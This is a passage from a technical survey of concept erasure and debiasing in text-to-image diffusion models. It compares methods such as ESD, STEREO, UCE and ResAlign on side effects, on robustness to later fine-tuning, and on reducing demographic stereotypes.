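The proof starts with the prompts in the horse region, which produce horses before erasure and do so with probability at most $q$ afterwards. By the smoothness assumption, their activations must have moved by at least $(1-q)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of other concepts' prompts lies in the same region and also moves, which gives the bound. The researchers estimated $L$ at 0.174 for ordinary changes of wording. With $q = 0.05$, the bound is 4.4 for horses and 1.5 for castles.

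Measurements support the idea that erasing a concept also affects neighbouring concepts. When the erasure method TRUST removed horses, the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer moved by 8.8 on average, while those for castles and cars moved by 3.1. When STEREO erased dogs, neighbouring concepts moved about 3.4 times as far as when it erased castles, and the entanglement of dogs is 3.3 times that of castles.

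The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that activations must shift, but a donkey prompt whose activation has shifted may still produce a good image of a donkey. The smoothness assumption limits how much damage a shift can do but doesn't guarantee any. The sampling assumption is hard to accept as written. Most concepts, such as teapots or volcanoes, probably don't overlap with horses, so far fewer than 81% of prompts about everything else could fall in the overlap. The assumption is more plausible if "other concepts" means only close neighbours.

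### The horse case

The paper compares thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier built on CLIP gives each picture one of 65 labels, and the researchers calculate six scores from the labels. The table shows four of the scores.

| Method | Horses erased | Horses from indirect prompts | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 75.5 | 100 | 100 |
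| ESD | 80 | 33.5 | 81.12 | 97 |
| SEOT | 81.5 | 38.5 | 97.06 | 99 |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5 | 23 | 71.42 | 100 |
| STEREO | 100 | 7.5 | 14.71 | 27 |

The first score is the percentage of pictures from prompts with the word "horse" that the classifier didn't label as a horse. The second is the percentage of horses among pictures from prompts that only hint at one, with words such as "jockey" or "saddle". An ordinary user could easily type such a prompt, and the model that ESD produced still drew a horse in a third of these cases. (SEOT changes the prompt's embedding during generation and leaves the weights alone.)

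The last two scores compare the erased model with the original. For the first, the researchers take each of seven neighbouring concepts, divide the share of pictures correctly recognised after erasure by the share before it, and average the seven results. STEREO's score of 14.71 means that its model drew the neighbours about 15% as reliably as before, on average. The last column gives the same average for three unrelated concepts, including cactus and melon.

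The neighbours of "horse" are pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra and mule. The first four are horses, so a developer who erases "horse" presumably wants them gone too. Part of STEREO's low score is therefore successful erasure, and part of ESD's high score may be a failure to erase. But STEREO also badly damaged donkey, zebra and mule. Its average over the seven concepts was 14.71, so even if the first four scored zero, the other three averaged only about 34.

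The score is even harder to interpret for dogs, because all five neighbours are puppies or breeds of dog. STEREO's 1.81 is therefore close to what the developer asked for, while ESD's 93.51 means that the model still generates beagles and huskies.

Entanglement explains only part of the damage in the horse case. STEREO's model kept only 27% of its ability to draw unrelated concepts, which by the paper's measure don't overlap with horses, so some of the damage must come from the way this version of STEREO edits the model. AdvUnlearn erased almost as many horses from direct prompts and kept 71% of the neighbouring concepts and all of the unrelated ones, although indirect prompts brought back more horses.

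### A limit in principle or of present methods?

Some of the conflict between erasing a concept and preserving related ones is unavoidable, because erasing every dog means erasing beagles. Whether erasing dogs must also damage a neighbouring concept such as donkeys is an open question. Averaged over five targets, none of the thirteen methods scored both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preserving neighbours. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, though, and TRUST came close, with 94.2 for erasure and 76.4 for neighbours. CPE scored 99.6 and 71.9. STEREO erased about as much as CPE, at 99.8, but scored only 18.0 for neighbours, so most of its damage wasn't necessary for erasure from direct prompts.

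The choice of method also seems to matter more than entanglement. The researchers tested four methods on five more targets, with entanglement ranging from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars. The average score for neighbours fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as entanglement rose, but on each target the best and worst methods were more than 50 points apart. Targets with low entanglement do look easier. AdvUnlearn erased castles completely and kept 83% of their neighbours, while SEOT scored 98 on both erasing castles and keeping their neighbours. No tested method passed both cut-offs for any target with an entanglement of 0.52 or more.

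A concept's entanglement also depends on the model and on when in the denoising it is measured. The value for castles rises from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured earlier in the denoising, and it is 0.72 in Stable Diffusion XL. Two concepts that overlap in one layer may be separate in another, so a more selective edit could in principle distinguish them.

Several papers claim a better balance between robustness and image quality. VisualErase resisted attack better than STEREO, and for Van Gogh's style it also had a lower FID (14.7 compared with 15.8) and a higher CLIP score. AVCE's FID on Stable Diffusion XL was 14.87, slightly better than STEREO's 15.02. SuMa came close to STEREO's robustness with a much smaller rise in FID. All three comparisons rely on measures of general image quality, which miss damage to neighbouring concepts.

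AVCE's results for nudity suggest that it may cause such damage. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's count of exposed female breasts fell from 185 to 27 (85%), and its count of bare feet fell from 87 to 8 (91%). Deng and colleagues count both as progress. But as with STEREO's low count of bare feet, the model may simply draw fewer people or less skin, which would make it less useful for harmless requests such as beach scenes. To show a better trade-off, a method would have to resist both text-based and picture-based attacks and still draw harmless subjects that users ask for, such as donkeys or swimmers.

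## Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

People who download an image generator often train it further to teach it an art style, a product or a face, and companies do the same for their customers. This training can bring back a concept that the developer erased, even if all the new pictures are harmless. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a model from which AdvUnlearn had erased nudity. Before further training, the model produced nudity for 2% of a set of prompts that tend to produce sexual pictures. After 200 training steps on harmless pictures, the rate was 10% with one data set and 30% with another. The rate before erasure was 36%.

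The size of the loss depends on the erasure method, the new data and how researchers measure it. Alam and colleagues posted SPQR, a benchmark for this problem, in November 2025. They describe a "general safety collapse", but their formulas imply that harmful output rose by less than 5 percentage points in every test in their tables. Studies that report the rates directly found much larger increases.

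### The unintentional attacker

For Alam and colleagues, an unintentional attacker is someone whose fine-tuning meets three conditions.

1. The data contain no harmful content.
2. The data are general pictures or come from a specialised field.
3. The training uses the ordinary objective, with nothing added to bring a concept back.

The person fine-tuning a model doesn't know which concepts the developer erased. For example, a company might train a model on classical sculpture or beach photographs without knowing that the developer had erased nudity from it.

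The benchmark has three training profiles, which differ in how much of the model they change. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Profile | What the training changes | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | Small LoRA adapters; the original weights stay fixed | 1–3 |
| Moderate | Cross-attention layers | 3–8 |
| Standard | All weights of the U-Net | 10–20 |

It also has three scenarios. The general scenario uses about 5,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO. The multilingual one uses about 5,000 pictures with translated captions for each of Arabic, French, Spanish and Hindi. The third covers styles and specialised domains, using about 5,000 illustrations, comics and stylised portraits, plus about 5,000 medical images. After training, the researchers give the model prompts known to produce harmful pictures and count how many of the resulting pictures the detectors flag.

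### How SPQR scores a model

The name stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. Let $h$ be the harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety drift is the change in $h$ during fine-tuning, and robustness $R$ depends only on that change:

$$\Delta_h = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}} .$$

Safety before fine-tuning is $S = 1 - h_{\text{before}}/100$. Prompt adherence $P$ is the CLIP score divided by that of an unmodified Stable Diffusion 3. Quality $Q$ rescales the FID so that the best of the compared methods scores almost 1 and the worst almost 0. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four:

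$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{R}} .$$

In the general scenario, STEREO scores 0.992 for safety, 0.927 for prompt adherence, 0.902 for quality and 0.383 for robustness, which gives

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.992}+\frac{1}{0.927}+\frac{1}{0.902}+\frac{1}{0.383}} = \frac{4}{5.806} \approx 0.689 .$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value, so STEREO's robustness score outweighs its good results on the other three measures.

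A model whose harmfulness doesn't change gets $R = 0.5$, because $e^0 = 1$. To score higher, it has to become safer during fine-tuning, which puts models that start out safe at a disadvantage. A perfect model that never produced a harmful picture, before or after fine-tuning, would score 1 on the first three measures and 0.5 on robustness, for an overall score of 0.8. That is lower than the scores of four of the eleven methods that Alam and colleagues compared on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which are all above 0.86.

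### What the benchmark found

The table gives robustness for six of those methods. The first three numeric columns use general data. The next two use the Standard profile and average over languages or domains.

| Method | Standard | Moderate | Lite | Multilingual | Style or domain | SPQR, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 | 0.411 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
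| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 | 0.866 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.956 |

RECE and UCE, which calculate new cross-attention weights with a formula, come out on top in the general scenario. STEREO is seventh of eleven. Two of its developers, Fahad Shamshad and Karthik Nandakumar, also worked on SPQR, so the benchmark at least doesn't appear to favour their method. (The paper's text gives RECE an overall score of 0.608 in the general scenario, but its four component scores give 0.956, the value in the results table.)

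Training with LoRA adapters did less damage to most methods, and STEREO's robustness rose from 0.383 to 0.923. Alam and colleagues explain that adapters change the model only within a small subspace, so they are less likely to overwrite what keeps a concept suppressed. In support of this, UCE's robustness fell from 0.923 to 0.671 when they raised the adapters' rank from 4 to 16, which lets adapters change the model more.

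The Lite profile also trains for much less time. With 5,000 pictures in batches of 16, it runs for roughly 310 to 940 steps, compared with about 3,100 to 6,250 for the Standard profile. Lite's learning rate takes the first 500 steps to reach its full value. Some of the apparent advantage of adapters may therefore come from shorter training.

AdvUnlearn did worse after fine-tuning with adapters than after full fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues attribute this to a narrow safety mechanism that small changes can bypass. This explanation would fit the usual version of AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder.

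Five of the six methods were less robust after fine-tuning on multilingual data than on general data, and only MACE scored better. ESD's score dropped the most, from 0.684 to 0.291, so fine-tuning made it slightly less safe instead of slightly safer. AdvUnlearn scored lowest with Hindi (0.045) and Arabic (0.054), compared with 0.319 for French.

A provider might not notice this loss of safety, because after training on general data the FID improved for all eleven methods and the CLIP score didn't fall for any. AdvUnlearn's FID fell by 57 points, so it must have been above 57 beforehand, while earlier studies measured between 16 and 20. The evaluation may have used fewer images, which raises the FID, or its copy of AdvUnlearn may already have been degraded before the training.

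### From scores back to harmful pictures

The paper and its supplement don't report how many harmful pictures each model made after fine-tuning. The formula for $R$ can be reversed to estimate the change:

$$\Delta_h = \ln\frac{1-R}{R} .$$

The next table does this for the general scenario with full training. It assumes that the researchers used the same prompts for the safety and robustness scores.

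| Method | Harmfulness before | Implied change | Implied harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | +1.7 | 12.3 |
| STEREO | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| ESD | 6.4 | −0.8 | 5.6 |
| UCE | 7.4 | −2.8 | 4.6 |
| RECE | 6.2 | −3.9 | 2.3 |
| MACE | 0.4 | −0.6 | below zero |

These changes fall short of a collapse. AdvUnlearn's lowest score in the paper, 0.011, corresponds to a rise of 4.5 points and came after full training, with the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. The detectors wrongly flagged 10% of safe pictures in the researchers' own check, and the tables give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be noise. STEREO remains safer than RECE after fine-tuning, even though STEREO's robustness score is much lower.

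MACE's result is impossible under these assumptions, because harmfulness can't fall below zero. STEREO has the same problem in the Lite profile. Its harmfulness score starts at 0.8, so even a fall to zero would give a robustness score of only 0.69, yet the table lists 0.923. Putting harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because robustness would then have to lie between 0.27 and 0.73, which rules out the scores for both AdvUnlearn and RECE. The researchers may have used different prompts for the two scores, or a formula other than the published one.

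To test whether lost safety can be recovered, Alam and colleagues reapplied three erasure methods after full fine-tuning on general data. They report that RECE regained 86% of its original safety level, ESD 81% and Forget-Me-Not, an older method, 60%. These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, because it implies that fine-tuning had made the RECE and ESD models safer, which would leave them no lost safety to regain.

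The benchmark also lacks a comparison with an unerased model trained in the same way. Thousands of training steps on everyday photographs may push any generator towards everyday scenes, whatever the prompt. That could explain why several erased models seemed to become safer.

### Rates from other studies

Li and colleagues report the percentage of pictures generated from sexual prompts in I2P that NudeNet flagged. They trained all the weights for 200 steps on one picture at a time, and averaged three runs. SafeGen is another method that changes the weights to suppress sexual pictures, and ResAlign is the researchers' own method.

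| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 36.0% | not reported | not reported |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

These increases are far too large to be explained by detector noise alone. With a second classifier and different prompts, the rate for AdvUnlearn also rose, from 0.3% to 12.3%, after training on DiffusionDB. That data set consists of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, so training on it may make an erased model more like the original again.

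Fine-tuning doesn't seem to make generators produce more sexual images in general. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the unerased model in four other ways, to learn dogs, paintings, Pokémon and faces, its rate stayed between 32% and 36%. The erased models therefore appear to have lost their protection.

These results conflict with SPQR's finding that ESD became slightly safer after training on general data. The two studies used different pictures and prompts, and SPQR trained for at least 15 times as many steps at ten times the learning rate. The test by Li and colleagues is probably closer to what a hobbyist does when fine-tuning briefly on characters or art.

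Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of content in an earlier study, *Unstable Unlearning*. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on other concepts of the same kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They also erased unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment), which they measured with Q16. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared before and after fine-tuning.

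| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 65% → 67% |

UCE was the most stable method here, and nearly the most stable in SPQR. But it had little protection against unsafe content to lose, since its model still produced unsafe pictures for 65% of the prompts before fine-tuning. UCE is also easy to attack with adversarial prompts. Q16's poor record makes the exact rates for unsafe content uncertain, but it doesn't affect the results on celebrities and objects, which came from other classifiers.

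Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models could draw erased objects that the prompt had not asked for. After MACE had erased cars from a model, a fine-tuned version drew a car when asked for an airplane. ESD, UCE and another method, SDD, each had the same fault in at least one test. The researchers measured this only for objects. If it also happens with nudity, a model that one person fine-tuned for a harmless purpose could show another person sexual pictures in response to a harmless prompt.

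### Training on related pictures

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, chose their training data based on the concept the developer had erased. When that concept was golf balls, they used a language model to list ten related concepts, from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained a golf ball. They then trained the erased model on one concept after another.

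Alam and colleagues classify this as a deliberate attack because the attacker knows which concept was erased and chooses related training data. An ordinary user could do the same by accident. For example, a golf shop might fine-tune a generator on images of clubs and tees without knowing that golf balls had been erased from it.

George and colleagues count a concept as revived when a classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the average CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, golf balls erased with ESD passed both thresholds after four concepts, and the classifier eventually found them in 54% of pictures. The figure reached 11% with UCE and only 4% with Receler.

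The second condition can hide a serious failure, because an image that matches its prompt poorly can still show a nude person. For nudity, the classifier's rate rose from 24% to 73% with ESD, from 16% to 70% with MACE and from 0% to 61% with Receler. The study still labels MACE and Receler as resistant because their CLIP scores were too low, but the classifier's rate is the better guide for nudity. Receler's results also show that a method may keep golf balls erased but not nudity.

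### Why harmless data can undo an erasure

Erasure and later fine-tuning change many of the same weights. Let $L_{\text{erase}}$ be a loss that is low while the concept stays erased, and let $g$ be the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss. After one small training step of size $\mu$, the erasure loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{erase}}(\theta - \mu g) \approx L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) - \mu\, g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{erase}}(\theta) .$$

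If the product $g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{erase}}$ is negative, the fine-tuning step also weakens the erasure. This can happen even when the new pictures don't show the erased concept, if learning them requires some of the same weight changes as relearning that concept. For example, fine-tuning on pictures of one celebrity might weaken the erasure of another.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model and proved that some of an erased concept returns whenever the changes from fine-tuning overlap with the directions that the erasure removed. Even a small overlap can matter if the training loss is nearly flat along those directions, because the weights can then move far along them. The proof doesn't show how much of the concept returns in a real generator, where the effect may be too small to see.

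Li and colleagues offer a related explanation. They suggest that current methods find weights that are safe only within a narrow region, so that any ordinary update can carry the model out of it. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount $\sigma z$, where the entries of $z$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$, which is low for a safe model, then rises on average by

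$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\sigma z) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right).$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a flatter loss means a more stable erasure. But real fine-tuning doesn't shift weights at random, so a model could be stable against random changes and still lose the erasure when trained on pictures of people.

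### Preparing for fine-tuning during the erasure

ResAlign, the method from Li and colleagues, includes simulated fine-tuning in the erasure itself. It minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + a\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + b\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right].$$

The first term is the negative of the usual noise-prediction loss on unsafe pictures, so it falls as the model gets worse at drawing them. The second is a retention term for harmless prompts, as in AdvUnlearn. The bracket measures how much of the harm returns in $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, the weights after fine-tuning. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the terms.

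1. The program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 5 to 30 steps. It chooses the data, learning rate and optimiser at random, and trains either all the weights or a LoRA adapter.
2. It measures the harmful loss of the copy and calculates how the weights before fine-tuning should change to reduce it.
3. It repeats this with other settings, averages the results and updates the model.

The second step would normally require tracing the calculation back through every step of the simulated training. ResAlign avoids this by treating the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between learning the new data and staying close to the start. In other words, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ minimises $L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$ over all weights $\theta'$, where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss. At the minimum,

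$$\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + \theta_{\text{FT}} - \theta = 0 .$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ shows that the gradient $x$ that the program needs satisfies

$$(H + I)\,x = \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{FT}}$ at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The program finds $x$ approximately in five rounds, without storing $H$ or the intermediate models. The whole erasure takes about an hour on one A100 graphics card.

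ResAlign had the lowest rate in the comparison after fine-tuning on both data sets, and its CLIP score of 31.03 was close to the original model's 31.17. Varying the simulated data seems to matter most. In a component test, the rate after fine-tuning was 22.7% without simulated training, 18.3% with a fixed simulation and 3.2% with varied data. When the researchers trained the model to draw particular dogs, painting styles, Pokémon and faces, the rates were 0.5% or less. They tested up to 500 training steps, so the method's resistance to longer training, such as SPQR's, is unknown.

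Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against. When the researchers mixed unsafe pictures into the training data, every method got worse. Once a fifth of the data was unsafe, most methods other than ResAlign produced unsafe images at close to the unerased model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs, but Li and colleagues argue that perfect resistance may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new.

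### Hardening a model after the erasure

A developer may already have an erased model and want to protect it without starting again. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a short extra round of training for this purpose. The developer first picks harmless concepts that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs. The program records the inputs $r$ to each layer while the model processes these concepts, and adds up the matrices $rr^{\top}$. The leading eigenvectors of the sum span the directions that the harmless concepts use most. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $M$, the program removes the corresponding part of every gradient $G$ during 100 further training steps:

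$$P = MM^{\top}, \qquad G_{\text{new}} = G(I-P) .$$

If an input $r$ lies entirely within those directions, then $(I-P)r = 0$, so the update doesn't change the layer's response to it. For a model erased with ESD, the 100 steps continue the ESD training under this restriction.

Aladawi and colleagues say that restricting the weight changes guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the mathematics doesn't support that. The restriction applies only to the developer's 100 hardening steps. A user who later fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way can change the weights in any direction. The calculation guarantees only that hardening doesn't change how the model handles certain harmless inputs, so any protection against fine-tuning has to be shown by experiment.

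The researchers tested this with a sequence of ten related concepts, as George and colleagues had done, and numbered the checkpoints 0 to 9. Meta-Unlearning is an earlier defence that simulates attacks during training. The percentages are the highest rates at which a classifier detected the concept.

| Model | Van Gogh's style returned at | Peak rate | Golf balls returned at | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
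| ESD | checkpoint 6 | 71.4% | checkpoint 1 | 75.0% |
| ESD with projected gradients | never | 28.6% | checkpoint 4 | 40.0% |
| ESD with Meta-Unlearning | checkpoint 7 | 35.2% | never | 22.5% |

"Never" means the concept stayed below the revival threshold, which was again 30% for the classifier. At its peak, the hardened model still produced Van Gogh's style in 28.6% of pictures, only 6.6 percentage points below Meta-Unlearning's 35.2%, despite the different labels. The choice of harmless concepts also affected the results. With tennis balls and footballs instead of pearls and eggs, golf balls returned at checkpoint 2.

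Aladawi and colleagues didn't compare the hardened model with one that received 100 more steps of plain ESD training, so part of the improvement may come from the extra erasure. Hardening didn't delay the return of golf balls when ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers. They didn't test nudity or violence.

Hardening takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning. The two methods also affect ordinary users differently. Meta-Unlearning ties the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that trying to train the erased concept back in damages the harmless ones. According to Aladawi and colleagues, the method can't distinguish an attack from legitimate training, so someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose could lose concepts they wanted to keep.

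## Reducing stereotypes by editing weights or prompts

Concept erasure doesn't transfer directly to stereotypes. A developer who erases nudity wants the model to stop generating it entirely, but a developer who reduces stereotypes about doctors wants the model to keep generating doctors while changing the mix of people shown.

Someone also has to choose the mix of demographic groups that the generator should produce. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, treat fairness as matching a distribution that the user defines. In one test, they reduced gender and race bias while training the model towards 75% young and 25% old people. *FairGen* (2025) steers a generator towards any preset distribution but does not specify which one is fair.

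Filtering training data can also accidentally change the balance of men and women in a model's images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the full data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* suggests this happened because the broad filters for sexual and violent images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI loosened those filters for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones, which reduced the bias.

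### Editing the weights with UCE

UCE, the erasure method that calculates new weights with a formula, can also debias a profession. The profession keeps its own output, and the developer adds some of each attribute:

$$v^* = W^{\text{old}}\left[c + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\right].$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of "doctor", and $a_1,\dots,a_p$ are the embeddings of attributes such as "male" and "female". The numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_p$ set how much of each attribute to add. The program finds them by trial and error.

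1. It generates pictures for every profession on the list, and CLIP labels the people in them.
2. If a profession's shares are within 5 percentage points of the target, the program moves it to the list of concepts to preserve.
3. For the other professions, it adjusts each $\alpha$ in proportion to the remaining gap. Too few women means more weight on "female".
4. It calculates new weights with UCE's formula and returns to step 1, until no profession is left to edit.

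(The published algorithm subtracts the desired share from the current one, which would push the wrong way. This is probably a sign error.)

The second step is there because editing one profession can change another. Making more doctors female might also make more teachers female.

Gandikota and colleagues tested the edit in 2023 on an early version of Stable Diffusion, using 250 pictures per profession and a target of half men and half women. They divided the gap between the desired and actual share by the desired share, so 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender.

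| Profession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Average of 35 professions | 0.67 | 0.22 |

For doctors, this means about 60 in 100 pictures show people of one gender, down from about 89. TIME, an earlier method without the growing preservation list, lowered the average only to 0.44. Debiasing also combined well with other edits, and the average was 0.27 when the researchers erased artists' styles and nudity from the same model.

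CLIP both guided the edit and produced these figures, so an error in its labels could make an unbalanced set of images look balanced at both stages. In the *BiasIG* tests, CLIP mislabelled some people's sex. For race, Gandikota and colleagues show more varied example pictures but give no figures, because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable.

### Steering with Fair Diffusion

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the guidance during generation. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the ordinary guidance formula, as Safe Latent Diffusion does, but this term can steer towards one attribute as well as away from another.

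A lookup table lists the prompts that need steering, such as "firefighter". For each picture, the program randomly steers either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, with equal probability. An operator who wants a 70/30 split can change the odds.

In their 2023 test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers generated 250 pictures for each of more than 150 occupations. They divided the occupations into a mostly female and a mostly male group and aimed for 46% to 54% women. The median of each group was clearly outside that range before steering and inside it afterwards. Some individual occupations still missed the range, partly by chance, since even a model equally likely to draw a woman or a man would miss it about a fifth of the time with 250 pictures. "Dishwasher" failed because the model often drew the machine.

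Random steering balances a large collection of pictures, but not necessarily the few that one user sees. If each of ten pictures is equally likely to show a man or a woman, at least eight will show the same gender about 11% of the time.

### Prompt rewriting in hosted services

Companies that run a generator on their own machines can intervene before the prompt reaches it. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without naming race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

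OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the technique. A press report in the AI Incident Database mentions pictures containing words that the user hadn't typed. In that report, Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, says coherent text rarely appears in a picture unless it is in the prompt, which suggests that the service was adding words to users' prompts.

Later services gave the job to a language model, which follows the operator's instructions to expand the user's prompt before passing it to the generator. In tests from March and April 2024, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found that DALL·E 3 turned a request for a banana into a paragraph about its colour, curve and background. The same step can act as a "diversity filter" if the language model changes "a group of pedestrians" to "a diverse group of pedestrians".

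Luo and colleagues compared three debiasing methods from 2023 and 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including PreciseDebias, which rewrites prompts with a language model. The scores cover sex, age and race, and higher is better. Because *BiasIG* scores can't go below 50, the last column shows how much of the original model's shortfall from 100 each method removed.

| Method | Score | Shortfall removed |
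|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 86.6 | – |
| Fair Diffusion (steering) | 89.2 | 19% |
| Shen and colleagues (fine-tuning) | 92.3 | 42% |
| PreciseDebias (prompt rewriting) | 93.4 | 51% |

Fair Diffusion may be at a disadvantage on *BiasIG*. Its main experiment aimed for equal numbers of men and women, while *BiasIG* uses population and workforce statistics.

Prompt rewriting did less well in a 2026 test on a newer model, Qwen-Image. Dai and colleagues asked a language model to make neutral prompts less stereotypical without changing the scene, and varied how much information it had about the stereotype involved. The combined score, from 0 to 100, rewards pictures that match the original prompt and avoid the stereotype.

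| What the rewriter knew | Stereotype rating, 0 to 5 | Pictures matching the prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Nothing about the stereotype | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| The closest stereotype in a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| The prompt's own stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |

Without being given the stereotype, the language model rewrote "a mover helping with relocation" as a professional mover in work attire, which doesn't address gender. When given the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender". The database search found the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When the researchers removed the right entry from the database, rewriting the prompts scored slightly lower than leaving them unchanged.

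Even the best result is uncertain. The same language model wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, and a second judge found no significant improvement in the combined score on a sample of 297 scenes. The rating of 3.39 also appears to come from the pictures that the researchers used to select stereotyped scenes, so part of the decrease could be due to chance.

### System prompts in newer generators

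Many recent generators use a built-in language model to read the prompt, instead of an older text encoder such as CLIP. The language model is given a system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* whether those instructions add stereotypes. They made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts with eight models. The four models with a built-in language model were more skewed on average than the four without one.

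That comparison can't isolate the language model's effect, because the generators also differ in size and training data. Changing the instructions within one model gives better evidence. The table shows the results for prompts that name only an occupation. Scores are averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and run from 0 for equal shares to 1 for complete uniformity.

| Instructions | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
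|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Default, with the user's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the default system prompt lowered the scores by only about 0.01, so that prompt explains little of the skew. A fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped. In one example, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", where "diverse" describes the places rather than the people.

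FairPro, the method that Park and colleagues propose, writes a new system prompt for each request.

1. The built-in language model reads the user's prompt and lists stereotypes that the picture might follow.
2. It writes instructions to vary whatever the user left open and keep whatever the user specified. For "a female data engineer", gender stays fixed while age and ethnicity can vary.
3. It processes the original prompt under these instructions, and the unchanged generator draws the picture.

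Across the whole benchmark, FairPro lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA1.5. It increased computation by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5.

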